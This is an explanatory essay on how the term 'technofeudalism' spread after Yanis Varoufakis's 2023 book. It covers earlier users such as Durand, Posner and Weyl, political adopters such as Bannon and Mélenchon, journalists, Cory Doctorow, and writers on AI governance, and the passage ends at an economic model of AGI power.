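# How the word "technofeudalism" spread after Yanis Varoufakis's 2023 book

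## What does "technofeudalism" mean, and who used the word before 2023?

Technofeudalism, also spelled "techno-feudalism", is the claim that digital platforms have replaced, or are replacing, capitalism with a system resembling feudalism. Its best-known advocate is Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, who argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism is already dead, "in the sense that its dynamics no longer govern our economies". Politicians, columnists and writers on AI have since taken up the word, many of whom share little of his politics. People can use it without accepting his theory, and some were using it years before his book came out.

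Historians disagree about what feudalism was. In a 2022 survey of the debate for New Left Review, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov described two main usages. Many Marxists use the word for an economic system in which peasants had their own tools and animals and worked with little supervision, and lords took part of what they produced, citing law or tradition and threatening violence if the peasants refused. This is called extra-economic coercion, which means taking income by political or legal force rather than through market exchange. Most non-Marxist historians use the word for a political order in which private lords held powers that now belong to states, and ordinary people had no appeal against them.

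Varoufakis's own definition is narrower. He calls rent the defining economic trait of feudalism, and his whole case depends on distinguishing rent from profit. Rent here means income from controlling access to something others need, while profit is what a producer keeps from market sales after paying costs.

### Varoufakis's argument

Varoufakis's argument has four steps, starting with central banks. In April 2009, after the financial crash, the G7 governments and their central bankers agreed to do whatever was needed to rescue the banks. Central banks created money and lent it to the financial sector at near-zero interest rates, while governments cut public spending. Varoufakis thinks this combination was self-defeating. Large companies could borrow for almost nothing, but their customers had less to spend, so they saw no point in building new production lines. They bought back their own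 shares instead, and the prices of shares, bonds and property rose whether or not the businesses behind them made money.

His favourite illustration is the morning of 12 August 2020, when Britons learned that national income had fallen by 20.4 per cent. Markets had expected a drop of no more than 15 per cent, yet the London Stock Exchange rose by 2.3 per cent. Varoufakis thinks traders guessed that a frightened Bank of England would create even more money, and bought shares before it did.

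Little of this money went directly to technology companies, but it raised their share prices. Their owners borrowed against those shares to pay for server farms, cables, warehouses, AI laboratories and engineers, which they could do without first earning large profits. Varoufakis notes that Tesla's shares rose from about $90 to over $700 during 2020, while its profit margins stayed just above zero.

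The second step is cloud capital, Varoufakis's term for the networked machines and algorithms that the owners built with the money. These shape behaviour and let their owners charge rent. Older capital, such as a steam engine, helps to make goods for sale and gives its owner power over workers who have no engine of their own. Cloud capital can also change what people want. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, for example, recommends something, registers how the user responds and adjusts its next recommendation. Amazon trains the user's tastes in this way and then sells the user the goods. He adds that companies first had to fence off the internet, which had been a commons, much as English landowners enclosed common land before capitalism. He points out that people still cannot prove who they are online without going through a bank or a platform.

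Varoufakis calls the owners of cloud capital "cloudalists" and says they live off two groups. Businesses that need the platforms to reach customers pay for access, which makes them "vassal capitalists". Ordinary users, whom he calls cloud serfs, pay nothing to use the platforms, but their unpaid posts, reviews, videos and even movements (a phone in a traffic jam updates Google Maps) add to the stock of cloud capital. He says wages take about 80 per cent of income at a conglomerate like General Electric and under 1 per cent of revenue at the big technology companies, though he gives no source for either figure. He is less interested in Amazon's warehouse staff, whom he calls "cloud proles", because he thinks a factory worker of the 1930s would recognise their situation at once.

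Varoufakis finally concludes that rent has displaced profit and platforms have displaced markets. He accepts that profits and markets are still everywhere, and that capitalist firms still produce all the goods and services that people buy and sell. But he argues that a growing share of what those firms earn goes to the platform owners, who now stand above them. He compares the present with the 1770s, when landlords still dominated Britain. An observer who called the new factory system "market feudalism" then would have been technically correct, he says, but would have missed what was happening.

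### One sale on Amazon

Suppose a small firm makes kettles for $35 each, all costs included, and sells them for $50. On its own website, it keeps $15 per kettle. On Amazon, it pays a commission on each sale. The book gives no rate for Amazon, but at an illustrative 15 per cent, Amazon takes $7.50, leaving the firm $7.50.

Why call Amazon's half rent? Varoufakis concedes that rent and profit look identical in the accounts, since both are money left over after costs. He separates them by asking what competition does to each. Say a rival starts selling an equally good kettle on Amazon for $46, and the first firm has to match it:

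| | Price $50 | Price $46 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the kettle | $35.00 | $35.00 |
| Amazon's commission (15 per cent) | $7.50 | $6.90 |
| Left for the kettle maker | $7.50 | $4.10 |

The kettle maker has lost $3.40 a kettle, nearly half its profit. Amazon has lost 60 cents a kettle, and if the lower price raises total sales from 1,000 kettles to 1,087, it has lost nothing overall. It also collects from the rival. Varoufakis's own examples work the same way. Sony earned large profits on the Walkman until imitators reduced them, whereas a landlord in an improving neighbourhood grows richer because other people are investing there.

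He defines cloud rent as whatever sellers pay for access to the platform, so the full $7.50 counts, even the part Amazon spends on running the site. The rate he does quote is the 30 per cent of revenue that Apple takes from developers who sell through its app store. At that rate, the fee on a $50 kettle would be $15, the maker's entire margin.

Varoufakis calls Amazon's marketplace a fief because he likens the firms selling there to vassals. A medieval overlord granted a vassal the right to farm or graze a piece of land in return for part of the produce, and sent a sheriff to collect it. Amazon grants a kettle maker a place on its site, and an algorithm collects Amazon's share. The algorithm also decides which shoppers see the kettle and which rival products appear beside it. Varoufakis defines a market as a decentralised place where buyers and sellers meet freely, which they don't do on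 Amazon. Two people looking for a kettle may see different pages, and neither can see or talk to the other. He argues that even in a town where one man owned every shop, the customers could meet and organise a boycott.

If Amazon removes the listing, the firm may lose most of its customers overnight, and Varoufakis thinks the fear of this replaces the force once used by a lord's armed men. A buyer who reviews the kettle does a little unpaid work on Amazon's cloud capital.

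The firm could try another platform, but Varoufakis thinks it would only be changing lords. He regards the contests between TikTok and Facebook, or Walmart and Amazon, as rivalry between fiefs, because the winner draws people into a different enclosure rather than offering them the same thing at a lower price.

### The word before the book

Varoufakis did not invent the term. Durand (2024), in *From Cyberpunk Dystopia to the Techno-Feudalism of Today*, finds it in the rulebook for the role-playing game *GURPS Cyberpunk*. The US Secret Service seized the manuscript on 1 March 1990, believing it was a manual for computer crime. The rulebook applies "techno-feudalism" to corporations that protect their workers in a chaotic world and expect loyalty in return. This use of the term describes a bargain between employer and employee rather than commissions and unpaid reviews.

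The word had reached economics by 2018. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, two market-minded reformers, used it in their book *Radical Markets*. Morozov, in New Left Review, quotes their warning that techno-feudalism "stunts personal development" much as feudalism had discouraged schooling and the improvement of land. Varoufakis says he was also trying out his hypothesis in talks and papers by 2018. He credits part of the word to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who coined "technostructure" in 1967 for the managers and officials running big American companies and government departments.

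The idea that capitalism might already be over comes more from McKenzie Wark, whose *Capital Is Dead* (2019) asked whether something worse had replaced it. Wark's new ruling class, the "vectoralists", control the channels that connect suppliers with every stage of production and distribution. Varoufakis writes that he drew courage from the book. He disagrees with Wark on one point, because he thinks the new power that Wark sees choking capital is itself a mutated form of capital.

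The French economist Cédric Durand used the word in a book title three years before Varoufakis did. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review essay in American Affairs, calls his *Techno-féodalisme* (2020) the first book-length treatment. Durand makes a weaker claim than Varoufakis. He argues that feudal patterns are resurfacing inside economies that still run on market production, but, as the World Socialist Movement's *Technofeudalism* points out, he does not say that capitalism has been replaced. He describes the idea of a techno-feudal regression as a hunch and "a possible starting point". English readers could learn of his argument from *Digital Serfs* (Darcillon 2023), a review that appeared in translation in March 2023, but the book itself was not published in English until 2024.

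Two other writers in 2020 used the prefix "neo" instead. Neofeudalism is the older and broader claim that modern societies are returning to feudal patterns of hierarchy and dependence, whether or not technology is the cause. Joel Kotkin, a conservative writer on cities, used the term in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* to attack "woke" technology oligarchs. He predicted that a propertyless class would work as nannies, cooks and personal trainers for the rich. He wanted to save American capitalism from this by subsidising and deregulating industries such as housebuilding, oil and cars.

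In *L'era del neofeudalesimo*, the Italian version of an essay on neofeudalism, the left-wing political theorist Jodi Dean (2020) suggests that capitalism may itself be turning into something worse. She counts extreme inequality, insecure work, monopoly and changes in the state among the signs. Technology matters to her mainly because networks concentrate rewards. People link to whatever already has many links, so the most popular item typically gets about twice as many as the second, which gets about twice as many as the third. Discussing Kotkin, she says that libertarian conservatives now imagine feudalism as the enemy, as they once did communism.

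Varoufakis, meanwhile, was repeating the word in public. His web page headed *Technofeudalism* lists several talks and interviews from May 2021 alone, including a lecture on "capitalism and its latest stage, technofeudalism". That title makes technofeudalism a kind of capitalism, which the book would deny. Two months later, in *Techno-Feudalism Is Taking Over*, an article for the commentary site Project Syndicate, Varoufakis (2021) made most of the book's argument. He used the August 2020 stock market story, described Facebook and Amazon as "private fiefdoms or estates" and said that their users were producing capital for free. He did not yet use the term "cloud capital", and he was more cautious about timing, saying only that techno-feudal relations had "begun to overtake" capitalist ones.

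Morozov reported in New Left Review that a video of Varoufakis discussing techno-feudalism with the philosopher Slavoj Žižek drew over 300,000 views in three weeks. Morozov also interviewed Varoufakis at length in *Discussing Crypto, the Left & Technofeudalism with Evgeny Morozov* (Varoufakis, 2022). In December 2022, Varoufakis applied the idea to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in another Project Syndicate column.

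### When the book came out

The British edition came out on 28 September 2023, both as a Bodley Head hardback (Books.ie's *Technofeudalism* listing) and as an e-book (Penguin's *Technofeudalism* page). The American edition followed on 13 February 2024, according to Penguin Random House's *Technofeudalism* page. The central claims were free to read from 7 September 2023, when Varoufakis posted the preface on his website (Varoufakis 2023, *Technofeudalism has just arrived… Read the Preface here*).

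Anyone who used the word in public before that month almost certainly didn't get it from the book, but may have got it from Varoufakis's columns or talks. An American who used it that autumn could have read the preface online or ordered the British edition. From February 2024 the book was on sale in both Britain and the United States, so it became easy to borrow the word from it. But using the word after that date is weak evidence of borrowing from the book, because Durand, Posner and Weyl, and Varoufakis's own articles had all used it earlier.

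## Which politicians adopted the word, and how did it fare against "oligarchy"?

Four months after the American edition of Varoufakis's book went on sale, the word appeared on the American right. Steve Bannon ran the last months of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and served briefly as chief White House strategist. He holds no office now, but his daily online show, *War Room*, has a large following among Trump's activists. The New York Times columnist David Brooks visited him at home in Washington on 21 June 2024, shortly before Bannon went to prison for contempt of Congress (Brooks 2024, *Opinion Today*).

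Bannon told Brooks that American citizens serve in the military, pay taxes and endure "this grind that is American late-stage technofeudal capitalism", and he asked what they got in return. The historian James Livingston reproduces the passage in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*. Bannon used "technofeudal" to describe a bad kind of capitalism, which contradicts Varoufakis's thesis that capitalism has ended. Bannon wanted to spread the ownership of assets as well as income, so that ordinary people had a stake in the economy.

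### Musk, NPR and Douthat

Bannon's next target was Elon Musk, with whom he fell out in December 2024 over H-1B visas. Musk wanted to keep the visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreign workers, while Bannon wanted to abolish them. In an interview with the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera the following month, Bannon said that Musk's "half-baked ideas" were really about "the implementation of techno-feudalism on a global scale". UnHerd (2025) used the phrase for something President-elect Trump had embraced, but the longer quotation in Livingston's essay shows that Bannon meant Musk.

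Bannon objected to Musk using his wealth to gain power for his own ends, not to money in politics. Musk had given roughly $277 million to support Trump's re-election, according to Confino (2025), in *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk's political influence*, and Bannon was happy for him to fund populists in Europe too. Musk is also an awkward example of a platform landlord, since most of his fortune came from shares in Tesla, a carmaker. When Varoufakis applied his theory to Musk in 2022, he wrote about Musk's purchase of Twitter.

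Bannon came closest to defining the word on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's second inauguration. He told NPR's Steve Inskeep that Silicon Valley's oligarchs rejected the basic principles of self-government, and he called their outlook "techno-feudalism" (Inskeep 2025, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*).

Two weeks later, on 31 January, the New York Times published an interview with Bannon by another of its columnists, Ross Douthat. Douthat had described the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as part of a new "tech right". Bannon replied that Andreessen and the others were progressive leftists who had changed sides on election night, and "oligarchs who believe in technofeudalism". He said they all wanted eternal life and were taking the country back a thousand years. He also said that their "business model" rested on feudalism, which sounds more like Varoufakis. But according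 to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting': Bannon scorches billionaire MAGA devotees in NYT interview*, he explained this by saying that the government had let these companies become monopolies in return for making the United States the world's technology capital. In that account, he did not mention commissions or users who work for free.

By early 2025, Bannon was using the word mainly for a belief, whereas Varoufakis uses it for an economic system. That system would work the same way even if every platform owner sincerely believed in democracy, and Amazon would still take a cut of each sale.

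Bannon's use of the word is arguably closer to what most non-Marxist historians mean by feudalism, a system in which private lords hold powers that now belong to states. In an interview on 3 October 2025 (Becker, *Steve Bannon*), he said that the "tech bros" do not believe in the nation-state and want to replace it with networks they control. He compared this with the world order he thought Xi Jinping had proposed at Davos in 2017, in which trade routes and supply chains centred on China would matter more than national borders.

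Bannon's remedy also differs from Varoufakis's. He called his movement "neo-Brandeisian", after Louis Brandeis, the American judge who opposed concentrated corporate power. He wanted to break up the technology monopolies and return to "entrepreneurial capitalism". When Becker asked whether this would hurt voters whose pensions depend on technology shares, Bannon said the new companies would be worth more than the old ones. Someone who accepted Varoufakis's theory would expect less from a break-up, because a kettle maker who switches platforms still depends on a platform owner.

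### Did Bannon get it from the book?

Livingston, who reviewed the book for Project Syndicate in February 2024, thinks Bannon "obviously" took both the word and the concept from reading Varoufakis, but he offers no direct evidence. Varoufakis seems to believe something similar. In August 2026, introducing a Marxist defence of his theory in *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had not imagined "the likes of Steve Bannon" would embrace the book. His belief is weaker evidence than a statement from Bannon, who does not appear to have named Varoufakis in public. Bannon instead brought up Christopher Lasch, an American historian who attacked the country's elites, when he spoke to Brooks, and he presented techno-feudalism to NPR as his own name for what he was describing.

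The timing supports Livingston, since the book had been on sale in the United States for four months when Bannon spoke to Brooks, and reviewers had been discussing it. Bannon also seems to pick up phrases from book titles. In the NPR interview he called Wall Street financiers "the lords of easy money", the title of Christopher Leonard's 2022 book about the Federal Reserve, and he did not mention Leonard either.

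But Bannon had been talking about serfs for years. In August 2018 he told New York Magazine that its readers were "nothing but 18th-century Russian serfs", better fed and better educated but owning nothing. He said the big technology companies take the data and intellectual property people generate all day, pay nothing for it and sell it at huge margins. The interview, *Steve Bannon on How 2008 Planted the Seed for the Trump Presidency* (Kulwin, 2018), also contains a version of Varoufakis's argument about central banks. Bannon said the Federal Reserve's balance sheet had grown from about $1 trillion in September 2008 to $4.5 trillion when Trump took office, and that the new money had enriched anyone who already owned shares or property. He also thought part of President Barack Obama's separate stimulus spending had ended up funding stock buybacks.

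Five years before the book came out, Bannon was already linking cheap money, share buybacks, unpaid data and serfdom. He did not use the word "technofeudalism" in the interview or develop these ideas into a theory. He blamed the serfs' condition on their lack of property and treated the technology companies as a further grievance.

Bannon used the image of serfs again before the 2020 election, when he said that people under 30 were drawn to socialism because "they're nothing but Russian serfs", in an interview published as The Western Journal's *Bannon*. This time he cited low wages, worthless savings accounts and the price of property. On 18 February 2021, Andrew Torba, who ran the far-right social network Gab, warned on Bannon's show that Silicon Valley would put chips in people's brains and turn them into "digital serfs", according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*.

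Bannon's views in 2018 resemble the book more than his later remarks about technofeudalism do, but they cannot have come from a book published in 2023, so similar ideas are weak evidence that it influenced him. Only his use of the word needs explaining. He may well have got it from the book, a review or one of the many interviews Varoufakis was giving at the time. Varoufakis's more distinctive terms would be better evidence, but Bannon doesn't use "cloudalists", "cloud serfs" or "cloud capital" in the passages where he talks about technofeudalism.

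Livingston explains the word's appeal to Bannon by arguing that populists on the left and right share an admiration for small owners, a faith in competition and a suspicion that finance lives off other people's work. Varoufakis writes that profit once "claimed moral superiority" over rent, as the reward of entrepreneurs who took risks. Livingston thinks Bannon makes a similar distinction when he sets honest producers against Musk. The comparison fits Bannon, who wants entrepreneurs back in charge, but it fits Varoufakis less well because he denies in his 2026 article that his case against the platforms is a moral one.

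### Mélenchon's route to the idea

In France the idea reached the left through Cédric Durand, whose *Techno-féodalisme* came out in 2020. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the founder of the left-wing movement La France insoumise, spoke at an event that the movement's think tank, the Institut La Boétie, held to discuss a later book by Durand on digital technology and the environment. One of the hosts asked whether Durand's analysis of technofeudalism was close to Mélenchon's analysis of "tributary capitalism". "Yes, absolutely!" Mélenchon replied, and he called Durand one of the movement's key intellectual references. *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism*, an article by Delamangue that Historical Materialism published in English in September 2026, opens with this exchange.

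The host used the word "technofeudalism", and Mélenchon agreed that the two analyses were close. The exchange is good evidence that Mélenchon sympathizes with Durand's theory but poor evidence that he uses the word. Bannon is on record using the word several times, but there is little sign that he shares the theory.

Mélenchon's own phrase, "tributary capitalism", uses a term from Marxist history. Some Marxist historians call a society "tributary" when its rulers use political force to take part of what people produce, and they treat feudalism as one variety of this. The phrase describes an economy that is still capitalist but extracts wealth in an older way. This fits Durand's view much better than Varoufakis's, because Durand does not say that capitalism has been replaced. Durand's book also came first, so the French movement did not need Varoufakis's.

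Delamangue finds neofeudal thinking in Mélenchon's book *Faites mieux !* (published in English as *Now, the People!*), although "neofeudal" is a critic's description. Delamangue's article first appeared in a journal associated with Révolution Permanente, a party to Mélenchon's left that wants workers to lead any challenge to capitalism. Mélenchon gives that role to "the people". An account of tribute would suit him because an employer exploits only employees, while the owner of a network that everyone needs can charge the whole population, including shopkeepers, students and pensioners.

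The movement calls its programme a "citizens' revolution". Historical Materialism's introduction to the article describes this as a popular challenge to "a renewed oligarchy" that would lead to a new French constitution, national sovereignty and ecological planning. So even a party with its own theory of tribute can call its opponents an "oligarchy".

### Biden's warning and Trump's guests

In the United States, "oligarchy" became the main word for the political power of technology owners within a few days in January 2025. On 15 January, President Joe Biden warned in his farewell address that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America". He also spoke of a "tech-industrial complex", adapting Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex. Five days later, photographs of Trump taking the oath of office in the Capitol showed Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg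 of Meta sitting behind him, giving the public an image to associate with Biden's warning.

Bannon adopted Biden's word at once. He played a clip of the speech on his show, and when the ceremony moved indoors because of the cold, he suggested that the organisers were protecting "the oligarchs", who were "too tender" for the weather. In the published Inskeep interview he says "oligarchs" six times and "techno-feudalism" once. He uses "oligarchs" for the people and "techno-feudalism" for what they believe, but listeners can understand "oligarchs" without having techno-feudalism explained to them. "Oligarchs" also covers financiers, whom Bannon counts as a separate set of oligarchs from those in Silicon Valley.

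Biden and Bannon used the same word but disagreed about who had power over whom. Biden seemed to be warning that very rich men were capturing the state. The evidence for this in January 2025 was fairly strong. Musk had paid for a large part of Trump's campaign and was about to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, a new body for cutting federal spending and staff. Trump had also just taken Musk's side against Bannon on visas.

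Bannon told NPR that Zuckerberg, Bezos and Andreessen "surrendered" after the election, and that Trump was displaying them as trophies. He said they had come to the inauguration because Trump and his movement "broke them". He said Musk had simply read the polls sooner than the rest, and had some influence but very little power.

The order of events gives Bannon some support, because men who controlled American politics would not have needed to wait for the result before choosing a side. But one would also expect people buying influence to wait until they knew who had won, as donors to an inauguration do.

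Inskeep asked why Musk was so dangerous if he had so little power. Bannon responded by praising Musk's support in the 2024 campaign, his plans for cutting the federal government, and the money and social media platform he could offer to European populists. He called the last two "tactical nuclear weapons". It is difficult to believe that a man with such weapons is only a trophy. Two weeks later Bannon told Douthat that the technology owners would destroy the world if nobody stopped them.

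Events since then have not settled the matter. Musk left the government in May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days. That September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which was closer to Bannon's position than to Musk's. In March 2026 Trump named Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle, but not Musk, to a technology advisory council. Trump evidently doesn't depend on any particular owner, though he has kept several as advisers.

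If Bannon is right about the surrender, "oligarchy" is the wrong word, since it means that a few people rule. The scene he describes, in which powerful men come one after another to show a ruler their loyalty, is in some ways more feudal. But those men are vassals in his account, while in Varoufakis's theory the platform owners are lords whose power comes from the businesses and users who depend on them, whoever is president.

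### "Tecnocasta", "oligarchs" and "tech lords"

Other politicians made similar complaints in different words. In January 2025 Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister of Spain, attacked the "tecnocasta", or "technocaste", of Silicon Valley. Spanish voters already knew "casta" from the left-wing party Podemos, which had built its early campaigns, a decade before, on attacking "la casta", its name for the country's political and business elite. Sánchez could extend a familiar insult to a new group without explaining cloud capital or claiming that capitalism was over.

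Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, preferred "oligarchs", and in February 2025 he began a national speaking tour called "Fighting Oligarchy". The choice suits his politics because he has spent decades criticising drug companies, oil companies and banks as well as technology firms, and "technofeudalism" would have left most of them out.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, has used "tech lords". Of the three terms, this is the closest to Varoufakis's, because it keeps the medieval image. But "lords" has long been an ordinary insult for people with too much power, as in "drug lords" or Bannon's "lords of easy money", and Khanna can use it without taking a position on rent or the end of capitalism.

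Bannon has also been moving toward "oligarchy". In the October 2025 interview with Becker, he called his enemies "tech bro-ligarchs" and the economy they dominate "late-stage capitalism". Sixteen months earlier, he had used nearly the same phrase for the economy when speaking to Brooks, but with "technofeudal" in the middle.

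## How have journalists, technology commentators and AI governance writers used it?

Journalists who covered the book in its first months usually explained the theory behind the word, even when they doubted it. A week after the British edition came out, Freddie Sayers interviewed Varoufakis for UnHerd (2023) about the theory, as well as globalism and migration. In *Did capitalism already die and nobody noticed?*, Lichtenberg (2024) declared himself a fan and then introduced the argument to readers of the business magazine Fortune, two days before the American edition came out.

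Leif Weatherby, who runs a digital theory centre at New York University, was harder to persuade. He reviewed the book for The Washington Post, and Varoufakis reposted the review under a flattering sentence from it, *It's hard to read this book and deny its power* (2024). Weatherby was impressed by the passages on people who lose their income when a platform suspends their account. But the book is written as a letter to Varoufakis's late father, who keeps asking whether all this is just more capitalism, and Weatherby tended to side with the father. He concluded that the book was illuminating "whether we adopt the term 'technofeudalism' or not", a line that Penguin Random House quotes to promote it.

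WIRED's interview with Varoufakis, *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), says the feudal comparison "isn't novel" and asks how Apple's app store differs from a shopping mall. Varoufakis answered that a mall charges a fixed rent, while Apple takes 30 per cent of every sale. This is a weak answer, because many malls also take a percentage of tenants' sales. He added that, by his calculations, cloud rent drains 35 to 40 per cent of GDP from the economy. He did not say which country's GDP he meant, and the figure is hard to believe. For the United States in 2023, even 35 per cent would be nearly $10 trillion, about six times the combined worldwide revenue of Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet.

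By May 2025 the thesis had reached an audience of investors. Bloomberg's Mishal Husain opened an interview with Varoufakis at the Qatar Economic Forum by summarising the thesis and naming the book, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

### Lords and serfs in the opinion pages

Trump's second inauguration gave journalists another reason to use the word. Jacobin's *Capitalism Is Changing, but Not Into "Neofeudalism"* (2025), which criticises the idea, notes that commentators had been using it to explain the political importance of technology billionaires. *Rise of tech giants fuels concerns over 'technofeudalism'* (2025), an explainer in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, credits Varoufakis with popularising the term but defines it mainly as the concentration of power in a few companies. It mentions rent only in a quotation from The Guardian. Much of the article lists market values,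 headed by Nvidia at $4.58 trillion, but a high market value is not evidence of rent, and Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips.

James Marriott, a columnist for the London Times, takes his idea of feudalism from Joel Kotkin's 2020 book and does not mention Varoufakis in *Tech bros threaten to make serfs of us all* (Marriott, 2025). He repeats Kotkin's picture of "digital serfs" who sell on Amazon or drive for Uber, which resembles Varoufakis's fiefs, but he is more interested in social mobility than in who collects the rent. He adds his own argument that merchants, lawyers and journalists helped to bring down the old aristocracy, and that AI may now take away the work that supports people like them, though he thinks this unlikely. That outcome would be just as bad if no platform charged a commission, so Marriott uses the image of feudalism without Varoufakis's theory.

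A month later, in *Tech titans can't be tamed as robber barons were*, another Times columnist, Duncan (2025), worried less about lost jobs than about AI concentrating wealth in a tiny group. She compared the technology owners to the American industrialists of the late nineteenth century, who were undoubtedly capitalists, rather than to medieval lords.

An August 2025 opinion piece in Malay Mail adopts the theory. It recommends taxing rent instead of wages and treating platforms as public utilities. Its idea of rent is broader than Varoufakis's cloud rent, since it includes income from intellectual property and asset speculation.

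By 2026 writers on both left and right were using feudal language about AI. Jim Hightower (2026), a left-wing populist from Texas, warns in *Big Tech Is Building a New Feudalism* that AI will let Musk, Bezos and others impose "feudal, fascist, technocratic" rule. His complaints, none of which involves rent, are about data centres that use up farmland, water and electricity, and about bots that replace workers. He mentions Varoufakis's book in a reading list he credits to the New York Times columnist Tressie McMillan Cottom.

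Kotkin used the same image from the right in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (October 2026). Reporters had described technology executives' private dinner with Trump and Xi Jinping as a show of deference to the politicians. Kotkin thinks the executives held the real power, and compares them to the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede. Bannon, by contrast, saw the executives at a similar gathering in 2025 as Trump's trophies. Kotkin's comparison doesn't depend on a theory of rent. He comes closer to Varoufakis when he predicts that the established companies will survive the bursting of the AI bubble because their income is already guaranteed. Kotkin used "neo-feudalism" in his 2020 book, and the new headline uses "techno-feudal", but editors often write headlines, so this is weak evidence that he has changed his vocabulary.

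### Cory Doctorow's version

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, takes the theory more seriously than most of these columnists. He coined "enshittification" for the way platforms first treat users well, then favour business customers at the users' expense, and finally squeeze both. In his review, Pluralistic's *Yanis Varoufakis's "Technofeudalism"* (2023), published the day the book came out in Britain, he wrote that it made "an excellent case" that capitalism had died a decade earlier.

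Doctorow illustrates the difference between profit and rent with a coffee shop that closes when a better one opens across the street, while its landlord can charge the next tenant more. In a 2026 podcast, Tanner Humanities Center's *Enshittification*, he added a test for whether a society is capitalist or feudal. Since every society has some rents and some profits, he looks at which side wins when they conflict. English mill owners wanted peasants off the land, to work in factories and make room for sheep, while lords wanted them to stay. The mill owners won, and Doctorow dates capitalism's victory to that point. He thinks platform owners now win such conflicts consistently.

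This test is clearer than anything in Varoufakis's definition, but Doctorow's figures overstate the case. He puts Amazon's fees at 50 to 60 per cent of a seller's takings. On the $50 kettle that would be at least $25, and a maker with costs of $35 would lose money on every sale. Totals that high usually include storage and delivery, which the maker would have to pay somebody for anyway. He also says that app store commissions bring Apple $100 billion a year and are its largest line of business, but Apple earned roughly that much from all its services combined, and about twice as much from iPhones.

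Doctorow and Varoufakis differ most over causes. In his review, Doctorow accepts the story about central banks, but in the podcast he blames changes in policy. He argues that governments stopped enforcing competition law, neglected privacy law and made it illegal to modify many products, so companies no longer had to fear rivals, regulators or their own staff. On this account, the platforms are old-fashioned monopolies with new tools, and governments could undo much of the damage. Varoufakis thinks cloud capital is a new kind of capital, and that it would still shape people's behaviour even if Amazon had five competitors.

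Their remedies still overlap. Doctorow thought Varoufakis's call for a "cloud rebellion" lacked detail and recommended his own book, *The Internet Con*, which proposes using law and reverse engineering to break the platforms' hold. Varoufakis told WIRED that he wanted a 5 per cent tax on Amazon transactions and a rule letting people who leave X for Bluesky keep their followers. This second idea, interoperability, is central to Doctorow's programme, but Varoufakis sees it as only a first step towards changing who owns cloud capital.

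They also disagree about what platform owners do with their money. Doctorow writes in his review that rentiers need not invest, although he makes an exception for technology companies' spending on cloud capital. Varoufakis went further in August 2026, denying that today's wealth consists chiefly of "rents lazily extracted from owning passive assets". He now says it comes from returns on enormous investments in machines, so the coffee shop's landlord is a poor illustration of his current position.

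Doctorow says the word "feudalism" "does different work for different people". He gives the example of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, for whom techno-feudalism is a bargain in which Apple or Google protects users from criminals and the users give up control of their devices in return. The 1990 role-playing rulebook describes a similar bargain, in which corporations shelter their workers in exchange for loyalty.

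### Varoufakis turns to AI

Varoufakis extended his theory to AI in *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (UnHerd, December 2025). He compares Amazon to Gosplan, the Soviet planning committee, which matched producers with buyers first and set prices afterwards. A shopper looking for an espresso machine sees the sellers that Amazon's algorithm has chosen, at prices the algorithm expects that shopper to accept, and Amazon takes up to 40 per cent. Better AI makes the algorithm better at steering people. He adds that governments now rent computing for health records and even military software from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which makes states dependent on the platforms too.

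Two months later, Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, divided the AI business into two parts. He considers a ChatGPT subscription an ordinary commodity, like a newspaper subscription. He expects this part of the business to collapse because the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a rival could offer something similar for free. The other part uses AI to collect cloud rent. An assistant that remembers everything a user has said could become so hard to leave that switching would feel like a divorce, and its owner could then charge sellers for recommendations. He also cites the grocery delivery company Instacart, whose technology he says makes it impossible for shoppers to compare prices.

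He expects the result to be unstable. As rents grow relative to wages, people have less to spend, so the profits of ordinary companies fall, and eventually the rents taken from those companies fall too. He likens this to predators eating too much of their prey, and predicts that the whole system will collapse.

Much of this is a forecast, and he offers no evidence that users are already so attached to their assistants. His prediction about subscriptions has not come true so far. Within months, the technology policy writer Littlejohn, in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, counted OpenAI and Anthropic among private companies worth over $1 trillion. Varoufakis could reply that high valuations are typical of a bubble.

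OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that worry many AI governance writers most, make their money largely by selling access to their models, so by his criteria they are among the more capitalist parts of the technology industry.

### AI governance writers

Few AI governance writers use the word explicitly. The clearest case is Brad Littlejohn, who says he has not read Varoufakis's book and draws instead on his own 2021 essay in American Affairs. He was writing about a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing, and the government tried to stop its agencies and contractors from dealing with the company. According to Littlejohn, officials later had to come back and ask for access because the technology had become too important.

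Littlejohn sympathised with Anthropic's refusal but was disturbed that a private company could dictate terms to an elected government. He defines feudalism as a system in which large property-holders, rather than public representatives, hold political power. His model is the Earl of Warwick, whose land and soldiers let him make and unmake kings in fifteenth-century England. His definition is roughly what most non-Marxist historians mean by feudalism, and it applies to an AI company whether its income is profit or rent. He proposes a stronger federal government, of the kind Theodore Roosevelt built against the railway and industrial monopolies.

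Among economists, Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, put the word in a title. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Pascal Stiefenhofer fears that whoever owns it will control the economy, and he measures the danger with a "power shift" index, the share of total income that goes to AGI workers and AGI-owned capital. His simplest model multiplies four inputs, each raised to a power that shows how strongly output responds to it:

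Output = A × (human labour)^α × (AGI labour)^β × (human-owned capital)^γ × (AGI-owned capital)^δ

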